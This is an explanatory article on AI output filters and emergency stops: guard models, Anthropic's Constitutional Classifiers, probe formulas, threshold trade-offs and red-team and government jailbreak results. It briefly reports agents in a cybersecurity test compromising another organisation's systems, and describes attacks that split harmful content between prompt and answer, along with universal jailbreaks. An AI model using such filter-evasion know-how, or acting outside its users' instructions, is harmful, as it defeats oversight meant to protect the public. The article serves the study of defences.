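# Output filters and emergency stops in generative AI

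## How filters and stops fit into a deployed model

Companies that run generative AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude usually surround the language model with programs that check what users type and what the model writes, and they keep ways to switch off parts of the service. An output filter is a system, separate from the model's training, that checks what the model produces and can block, replace or cut it off. Most filters use a classifier, a program that scores how likely content is to belong to a category, such as threats or instructions for making weapons. An emergency stop works on a larger scale, halting a feature, a group of users' access or a whole model.

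Filtering is much older than chatbots. Early online services matched text against lists of banned words, which cannot distinguish a real threat from a remark about being willing to kill for a cup of coffee (a test sentence in OpenAI's guide to its moderation tool). Classifiers that learn from labelled examples came next. Google's Perspective API scored online comments for toxicity, and Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described the OpenAI classifier that scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. These tools suited chatbots poorly. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, objected that none of them treated the user's words and the AI's words as separate problems, and that each enforced one fixed policy. Their alternative, which Meta released in December 2023, was a guard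 model, meaning a language model trained to classify prompts and answers. Llama Guard is given a written policy along with the conversation, and its score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word of its output. Other guard models followed, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers put filters of this general kind around a commercial model.

### The path of one request

Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. Before the question arrives, the company has already trained the model to decline some requests. A trained refusal can draw on the whole conversation, so it handles context far better than a word list. But the same model both interprets the request and decides whether to answer it, so a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, can corrupt both steps together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*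 (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers are needed because roughly one in twelve still got past the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

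The prompt check uses only the user's words. A question about buying a tiger is reasonable, so it passes. To save time, many services run this check while the model is already writing. In the version in OpenAI's guide, a flag cancels the answer and the user gets a stock apology, which wastes some computing time on text that nobody reads. A more serious limitation is that a prompt check has to predict what the model will write. In one of the guide's examples, a request to describe a scene from a violent film in detail passes the prompt check, but the output check blocks the answer.

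Filters that predict harm from the prompt alone also block some harmless prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured a pipeline with a filter called Jev in front of a language model. Jev blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 181 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound similar. Of the 27 harmless XSTest prompts that were refused, Jev blocked 24 and the model refused three. Another version of the pipeline blocks a prompt only if its score exceeds an upper limit. Prompts with uncertain, mid-range scores go to the model, and Jev checks the answer instead.

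Most chat services stream a model's answer, showing each token (a word or part of a word) as the model generates it. A filter that acts during streaming has to judge an unfinished answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra's activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each token. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the stream while a separate check evaluates the text, then either resumes the answer or blocks it.

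When a harmless prompt gets a harmful answer, only a check on the output can catch it. In one paper's example, Llama Guard labels the user's question safe but labels the model's answer, which tells the user to go to the zoo and steal a tiger, unsafe as criminal planning. An output check can wait for the complete answer or clear it in pieces. The guard described in *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, can do either, and in streaming mode it holds back each sentence until that sentence passes. OpenAI uses two models. A fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics and sends whatever it flags to a second model, which reasons about where the response falls in a written list of threats and blocks high-risk responses.

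An output check has the text but little information about its context. Markov and colleagues counted "I will kill you" as violence, but conceded that the same line may be unobjectionable in fiction. Sometimes the check doesn't run at all. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the developer learns of it only from an error message inside the response. Microsoft put availability ahead of protection. A service could instead withhold the answer until the filter recovers, but its users would then lose the service whenever the filter failed.

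Reviewing exchanges afterwards can reveal misuse that no single exchange shows. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who build an attack from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions or accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one way to look for such patterns, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose an influence operation whose separate posts look ordinary. Reviewers have far more context than a live filter, but they see an exchange only after the user has received the answer.

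Refusals from these different sources can look much the same to users, but developers can tell some of them apart. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists an error code for input that fails validation, a "refusal" marker for an answer that a classifier interrupts, and ordinary text when the model itself declines. The marker arrives in a technically successful response, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it.

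### What a company can do about a flag

A flag marks content as suspect, and the company still has to choose what happens next. The main options, in order of reach, are these:

1. Block the answer. Microsoft's service rejects a flagged prompt with an error and normally withholds a flagged answer, or cuts it short if streaming has begun.
2. Replace it. Many chatbots substitute a canned apology. Anthropic can also add instructions to the model's system prompt, the standing text that guides its behaviour, so that the model writes a different answer in the first place.
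3. Use a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can set this up for Claude.
4. Retract text already on the screen. Fortune (2025) described the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek typing out an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleting it and offering to talk about something else. A fast reader, or anyone recording the screen, keeps the text.
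5. End the conversation. OpenAI runs a monitor that can pause or end a session in which Astra seems to be acting outside the user's instructions. Some requests carry no identifier that links them into a conversation, and for those the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause anything automatically.
6. Suspend the account. Microsoft emails the customer first and typically allows a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. OpenAI has milder steps too, such as moving an account to stricter blocking.
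7. Withdraw a feature, for everyone or for some users. Before launching the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic built in an option to disable it for accounts that showed signs of misuse.
8. Shut down the model. This ends every use of it, including the products that other companies have built on top.

The severity of a company's response should depend on how much it trusts its detection. *SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation for encrypted messaging, treats detection and response as separate design choices, and suggests that a weaker response may be appropriate where a machine-learning classifier gives less certainty than a match against known material. In a chatbot, likewise, a doubtful flag might justify a fallback, where the user still gets an answer, but hardly ever a ban. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge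 is useful to both attackers and defenders.

Withdrawing a feature from some or all users, or shutting down a model, is an emergency stop. A filter acts automatically on one exchange at a time, and a mistake usually deprives one user of one answer. People typically order an emergency stop after an incident or a discovery about the system as a whole, and it removes acceptable uses along with harmful ones. An emergency stop also works when there is no answer to a user for a filter to block, as when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after agents in a cybersecurity test compromised another organisation's systems. Automatic detection can still lead to a stop. When monitoring of Astra inside OpenAI finds a problem, it pages staff who can halt the work.

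### Thresholds and errors

A filter acts when a score exceeds a set threshold. Microsoft grades violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and blocks medium and high by default. For image models in its catalogue, it also blocks low.

A false positive is acceptable content that the filter blocks, and a false negative is content the policy forbids that the filter lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, because the scores of harmful and acceptable content overlap. If a murder scene from a thriller and a real threat both score 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 blocks both and a threshold of 0.7 lets both through. Getting both right requires a better classifier that scores the threat higher than the scene.

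The right setting therefore depends on which error does more harm. OpenAI's guide suggests that a creative-writing platform might set a higher threshold for some sensitive topics and accept that more borderline text gets through. Tightening a whole set of safeguards can block more benign requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

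Researchers summarise a filter's errors with precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the filter flags. A filter that blocks everything has perfect recall and very poor precision. The F1 score combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When harm is rare, a filter with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still block far more acceptable exchanges than harmful ones. For example, a hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. If its filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05% (one in 2,000 acceptable exchanges), it blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 acceptable ones.

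| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

The filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges but acts on about 5,095 exchanges in total, so its precision is under 2% and its F1 score is about 0.04. The engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate about fiftyfold to make even half of its flags correct. The flag rate, the share of all traffic on which the filter acts, is only 0.05%, and on its own it doesn't show that most of the flags are wrong.

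Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here because the filter scores 99.95%, while a filter that never blocked anything would score 99.999%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labellers, and switched to F1 scores on small samples chosen from each category. Harmful content was more common in their real traffic than in the invented example, with 0.04% of sampled prompts involving self-harm and 0.017% involving hateful threats. At those rates, the invented filter would have a precision of about 43% for self-harm and 24% for threats, so most of its flags would still be wrong.

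Whether a precision of 2% is tolerable depends on what the company does with the flags. If 5,000 people in 10 million exchanges get an answer from a weaker model, few will mind much. If the company suspends an account on every flag, it makes about 50 mistaken suspensions for each justified one. Average precision also doesn't show which users the errors affect. Google's guidance for developers warns that classifiers can wrongly flag text containing words such as "Black", "muslim" and "gay", because comments that contain them are more often abusive in the training data. An early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, so a security researcher is likely to get far more false positives than someone asking for recipes.

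Published test scores need the same care, since test sets contain a far larger share of harmful content than live traffic does. Almost half of the prompts that Inan and colleagues collected to train and test Llama Guard were harmful. On a set like that, the invented filter would have a precision above 99.9%, with the same error rates that give it under 2% in service. Scores also vary widely between tests. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares guard models' F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and a later version of Llama Guard gets 45.2 on one set of answers and 89.8 on another. This may be partly because test builders define harmful content differently. Inan and colleagues had already found that such differences made fair comparison difficult, since even policies with the same categories can have different thresholds for what to allow.

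## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Because test builders define harmful content differently, a company that wants a consistent filter has to write down its own definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this document a constitution. It lists in ordinary language what a filter should block and allow. Language models use it to generate a large set of examples, and Anthropic trains a classifier on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version in January 2025. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a successor that needs far less computing power to run. Both papers come from teams at Anthropic and deal only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where the company's main fear is that detailed instructions could let a non-expert do an expert's work.

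### From a written list to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues' paper includes a constitution for chemical weapons. The section on harmful content covers obtaining, making and weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly, as well as evading the checks on their sale. The section on harmless content is far longer and includes school chemistry, cooking, batteries, perfume and the safe storage of household products. It also includes some clearly bad requests, such as making counterfeit money, because they have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The classifier should let those requests through and leave the model to refuse them, as it was trained to.

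The harmless half needs this much detail because a classifier trained mainly on weapons questions might treat any chemistry as suspicious. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted topics was essential for limiting mistaken refusals, and that leaving out the harmless list also reduced resistance to attack. The two effects are probably connected, because if school chemistry gets high scores, engineers have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking it, and more attacks then score below the threshold.

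Anthropic generates the training data with a "helpful-only" model, a version of Claude trained to answer everything. This model writes questions for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model discards refusals, which would otherwise be mislabelled. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and wraps some of them in known kinds of jailbreak, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. A further model generates new attacks. Finally, Anthropic adds ordinary harmless questions and answers that it collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

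The 2025 system had two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned on this data. One scored the prompt. The other scored the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer would be harmful. The service cut the answer off once this score passed a threshold. The service can't undo a stop, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training therefore moved gradually from each token's own score to the running maximum. Starting with the maximum would have made training unstable, because the classifier would have learned from only the highest-scoring token in each example.

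A filter that works this way can stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, and 117 (1.17%) had already become harmful before the filter stopped them.

When the policy changes, the company can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic still works this way. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) credits a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier with cutting biology-related fallbacks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%. But the classifier learns from the examples and never applies the written rules directly, so a clear list doesn't guarantee that every decision will follow it. Chemical weapons are also unusually easy to write a list for, because a treaty already names the chemicals, while no comparable treaty covers hateful or politically sensitive speech.

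### What the 2025 tests measured

The January 2025 paper is best known for two results, each from a different system: a long test in which human testers found no universal jailbreak, and a refusal rate low enough for a commercial product.

The human test used an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets answers to most forbidden questions in a domain. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions. A language model with a list of key facts judged the answers, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. Nobody got all ten in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. One report seemed to succeed, but a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier raised a flag. The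 prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could hardly have released it. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's January 2026 summary of the later work, mentions that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers.

For the practical version, the team wrote a longer harmless list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Automated jailbreak attempts, including kinds absent from the training data, succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Most of the text they processed came from prompts,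 because the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The paper reports no comparable human attack on this version.

Blocking most harmful information can greatly reduce risk even if some gets through, because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-step process, assuming that a user of an unrestricted model has a 95% chance of completing each step and so roughly an 8% chance (0.95^50) of completing them all. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume that a user of the guarded model gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, where the chance of success drops to 50%. The average chance per step is then 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 is about 2 in a million. This calculation gives the attacker only one try at each step. They acknowledge that a real attacker can ask again after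 a failure, so the guarded model would reduce a patient attacker's chances by much less.

### The exchange classifier

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. An attacker could split harmful content between the prompt and the answer so that neither looked dangerous alone. Such attacks also make the model less competent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. This did not reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

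Anthropic's exchange classifier scores the answer together with its prompt. It checks the prompt first, then each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. A phrase that looks innocent alone can therefore get a high score when read with the request it answers. Anthropic found that the existing prompt classifier could do this job without special training. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair of separate prompt and answer classifiers, because a larger model now had to process the answers.

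Human attackers had a harder time with the exchange classifier. The paper defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets more than five of eight CBRN questions answered with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in the older pair of classifiers, including four that worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours each on average. They found two in the exchange classifier, one of which worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours.

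### A cheap check before the expensive one

The team built a two-stage cascade to reduce computation. A model about a third the size of the main classifier scores every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the main classifier. A false alarm from the small model uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user, so engineers can set its threshold low. The small model escalated about 10% of traffic.

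The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer main classifier with more efficient software cut compute threefold by itself, so much of the saving did not depend on having two stages. The small model accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to process everything.

The January 2026 system replaces the small model with a linear probe, a formula that computes a score from the activations of the model writing the answer. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

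At each token t, the probe computes

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here a(t) is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The logit z(t) can be any number, and the formula for p(t) converts it to a probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of zero gives a probability of 50%.

One odd token can produce a very high logit, and in a streaming filter a single flag ends the answer. During training, the team therefore averages the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

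s(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one jumps to +20, the average is −2.5, and the exchange still looks harmless. Several suspicious tokens in a row would raise the average further. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

The labels create another difficulty. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to make a judgement at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The team's loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, avoids this by giving each position a different weight:

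loss = sum over t of v(t) × error(t)

v(t) = e^(s(t)/τ) / (sum of e^(s(u)/τ) over all positions u)

The error(t) term is the standard cross-entropy penalty, which grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. The weights v(t) sum to one, and positions with higher logits get more weight. The setting τ controls how strongly the high logits dominate. At the team's setting of τ = 1, a position with a smoothed logit of +3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one at −4. The probe can therefore score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even if harm follows. In a harmless exchange, any position with a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

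Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attackers' success rate, and using both worked best. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe beat the small classifier from the cascade and nearly matched the main one, although it flagged benign scientific requests more often. The attacks were a fixed set, so nobody could adapt them to the probe.

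Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its text. The experiments more directly support a narrower claim, that the probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The team chose the mixing weights for this comparison using the same data it used to measure success, which can inflate the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

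In the final system, the probe screens every exchange during generation. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives +2, which on its own would count as suspicious, and the classifier gives −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. If the classifier gave −1 instead, the final score would be +0.65. The probe depends on the activations of one model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, so each new model needs its own probe.

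### Cost and refusals

Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system scored real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, but its results did not determine which queries were refused. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and would have refused 0.05%.

The table compares the four systems. The first four columns of figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the last column shows a 95% interval calculated from their counts.

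| System | Relative cost | Production refusal rate | Serious vulnerabilities found / red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
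| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

According to Anthropic, the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% reported for the 2025 version. This reduction doesn't depend on only a few events.

The refusal figures are harder to interpret, because Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives two for the older design without reconciling them. Sharma and colleagues' 0.38% is the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, with classifiers trained on a chemical-weapons constitution. The 0.073% is the refusal rate on production traffic in the first week after deployment, for a version of the older pair that Cunningham and colleagues built for their own comparison. They used different underlying models and a constitution covering all CBRN weapons, and tuned the thresholds to refuse 0.1%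 of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

Differences in tuning and traffic could easily account for a gap of this size. Sharma and colleagues had set much looser limits, including up to 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat queries. The refusal rate also depends on the constitution. When they applied their improved method to the broader CBRN constitution from the human test, the system refused about 1.74% of production traffic.

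The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is about 32% from a baseline of 0.073%. The final system also refuses more than the exchange classifier or the cascade, so its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries may have been real attempts to get weapons information, and nobody can calculate the filter's precision without knowing how many. Scientists probably get a disproportionate share of the mistaken refusals, because the probe flags benign science at a higher rate. Sharma and colleagues had also found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

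### How strong is the evidence of robustness?

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust they tested. It has the lowest discovery rate in the table, about a quarter of the older pair's, but the rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries.

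Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If discoveries occur independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives a range of averages that could plausibly have produced an observed count. The 95% range is 6.9 to 22.2 for 13 discoveries and 0.03 to 5.6 for one. Dividing these ranges by the number of queries in thousands gives the intervals in the table. The intervals for the older pair (0.0100 to 0.0320) and the final system (0.0001 to 0.0281) mostly overlap.

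Two systems with overlapping intervals may still differ in vulnerability, so a direct comparison is useful. The final system received 22% of the queries sent to it and the older pair combined, and accounted for one of their 14 discoveries. If both had the same underlying vulnerability rate, the final system would account for one or none of the 14 about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence of progress, with 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If the rates were equal, a difference at least that favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time.

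Even these calculations are generous, because attacks aren't independent. One skilled participant may submit thousands of queries and then find several related weaknesses. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the two later systems by raising the maximum reward to $35,000, giving participants sample questions with marking criteria, and replacing four of the eight target questions. The higher reward and added information should have helped the attackers, which makes the low counts somewhat more impressive, but the effect of the new questions is unknown. The newer designs are probably harder to break than the older pair, but the data can't show by how much, or whether the final system is stronger than the cascade.

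The absence of a universal jailbreak is only limited evidence of the final system's robustness. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treated the January 2026 result as a first for Anthropic's defences (CNAS, 2026). But the version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* for the ICLR machine-learning conference made the same claim about the two-stage cascade, after more than 560,000 queries in which no attack drew detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote in the later version, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade's clean result in the bounty therefore did not predict what better-equipped attackers could do, and the final system's clean result came from fewer queries.

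A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic exempts some users whom it has vetted by hand. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Next Web article that drew on a risk report Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a much larger gap: the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Red-teaming the classifier would not have revealed this. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the whole system end to end, having found that software faults could work as well as a jailbreak.

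### Government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most demanding outside tests of the classifiers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both bodies tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

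Anthropic gave the testers advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks: unprotected versions of its models, details of the safeguards and direct access to the classifiers' scores, so they could see whether each change to an attack was helping. Their success doesn't mean that a typical user could do the same. But a company defending against weapons programmes has to consider skilled and well-funded attackers, and tests like these come closer to that threat than a public bounty does.

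In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, though the effort required had risen sharply in some cases. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer. It credited extra layers of protection at several companies, naming Constitutional Classifiers as an example, but did not identify the two systems, so the comparison can't show how much the classifiers contributed.

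Protection was much weaker outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Every target question in Anthropic's red-teaming concerned CBRN weapons, so the results don't show how well the same method would work for harassment or political propaganda, where it would be much harder to agree on a constitution.

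In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its final system, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This matters because Anthropic's estimates of how hard its system is to jailbreak rely heavily on hours of human work, and a program can keep trying at little cost. Anthropic itself reported a more favourable government verdict that year. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* states that CAISI researchers had tested that model's cybersecurity safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but those safeguards target a different kind of harm.

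British testing then became less certain. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Anthropic had declined a second time by September 25, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

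## Stopping an answer or a conversation partway

The 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers sometimes stopped an answer only after it had become harmful, and any service that streams its answers runs the same risk. A filter works best when it can check the whole answer, but by then the company has either kept the user waiting or shown unchecked text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice between delay and leakage as the central weakness of filters built for complete answers. Some Chinese chatbots delete the text afterwards, but this doesn't undo the leak.

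The same difficulty can arise when a user's conversations with a chatbot gradually become dangerous over months. The company then has to decide whether to end a conversation, and either wrongly ending it or wrongly letting it continue can do serious harm.

### Buffers, chunks and single tokens

A service can hold back the whole answer in a buffer, check it in chunks, or check every token as the model writes it. Take an answer of 640 tokens from a model that writes 50 tokens a second. Leaving aside the time the filter itself needs, the methods compare like this:

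| Method | Wait before the first words | Unchecked text the user may see | Tokens the filter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer the whole answer | 12.8 seconds | None | 640 |
| Hold back each chunk of 32 tokens | 0.64 seconds | None | 6,720 |
| Show text at once and check every 32 tokens | None | Up to 32 tokens | 6,720 |
| Check every token before showing it | Almost none | None | 640 |

The chunk figures assume that the filter rereads the answer from the beginning each time, so it reads 32 tokens, then 64, then 96, and so on. An answer twice as long would need almost four times as much reading. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares this method with token-by-token filtering. The team's ordinary guard model, which received the growing answer again after every 32 tokens, slowed down sharply as answers got longer, while the processing time of the token-by-token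 version, Stream Qwen3Guard, rose nearly in proportion to length.

Checking every token works only if the filter can keep up with the model. *Predict, Don't React*, a paper from the Japanese company SB Intuitions, reports that the filters it tested took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the slowest took slightly less time than Llama 3 8B, a small open model, takes to write one token, and about a tenth of the time the 70-billion-parameter version takes. A service with the hardware to run both could therefore check each token before showing it. The disadvantage is that the filter has to score an unfinished answer.

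### A label that changes as the words arrive

Suppose a chatbot helping someone plan a working day writes, "You should shoot her a message before lunch." After "You should shoot her", the text looks like incitement to violence, and a filter could reasonably give it a high score. The next two words, "a message", make it plainly harmless. The same opening could have led to a real threat, so a filter that had only those four words would be wrong in one case or the other.

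One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more than one flag before stopping the answer. Suppose the filter flags only "shoot" and "her" in a harmless sentence. If the rule requires one flag, the answer ends at "shoot". If it requires two, the answer ends at "her", and if it requires three, the user gets the whole sentence. But a three-flag rule would also let through more of a real threat before stopping the answer, and might never stop a short one.

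Li and colleagues measured this trade-off by raising k, the number of flagged tokens needed to stop an answer, from 1 to 10. Precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, but recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, so the share of harmful answers that got through rose from roughly 1% to 9%. They leave the choice of k to the company, but suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for a customer-service bot, where needless interruptions matter more.

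Their rule counts flags anywhere in the answer, whereas the Qwen Team requires two in a row. The difference matters in long answers. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, at random. A harmless answer of 3,000 tokens would contain three wrong flags on average. A rule that stops at the third flag would cut off about 58% of such answers, compared with about 0.3% for a rule that needs two consecutive flags. Real errors cluster, as they do in "shoot her", so the 0.3% figure is too low. Still, a running count gets stricter as the answer gets longer, and it's hard to see why a company would want that.

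### Labels for single tokens

To train a filter that scores tokens, engineers need to know which tokens are harmful, but people often disagree about this. The Qwen Team found that agreement on single tokens was low, so it asked its human annotators to mark sentences instead. The four main designs differ mostly in how they get around this disagreement.

Li and colleagues used grammar to label harmful words in their dataset, FineHarm, which has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Of the answers, 44% are harmful. Some came from an existing safety dataset, and an "uncensored" model wrote others, which three established filters voted on. A language model then labelled each sentence, and the team discarded any answer whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole answer. In each harmful sentence, software marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and ignored words like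 "the" and "of". This rule is crude, since it would count "kitchen" as harmful in "Hide the stolen phone in the kitchen", but the team found it more reliable than asking a capable language model to pick out the harmful words.

The filter they trained on FineHarm, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), scores each token using the prompt and the text so far. During training it also has a second scorer for the complete answer, and a penalty links the two:

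penalty = −log(1 − A + A × T)

Here A is the score for the whole answer and T is the highest score of any token in it. If A is 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 when T is 0.2 and 0.05 when T is 0.95. Training therefore pushes the monitor to give a high score to at least one token in every harmful answer. In a harmless answer, A is close to zero and the penalty almost disappears whatever the token scores are, so only the token labels discourage false alarms. Removing the penalty from the largest version reduced the share of harmful answers it caught from 97.2% to 92.4%.

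Stream Qwen3Guard is trained to detect the point where an answer becomes harmful. It has two classification heads, which are small output layers on top of one language model. One head classifies the finished prompt, and the other classifies each token of the answer. Both assign a category of harm and a risk level of safe, unsafe or an intermediate "controversial".

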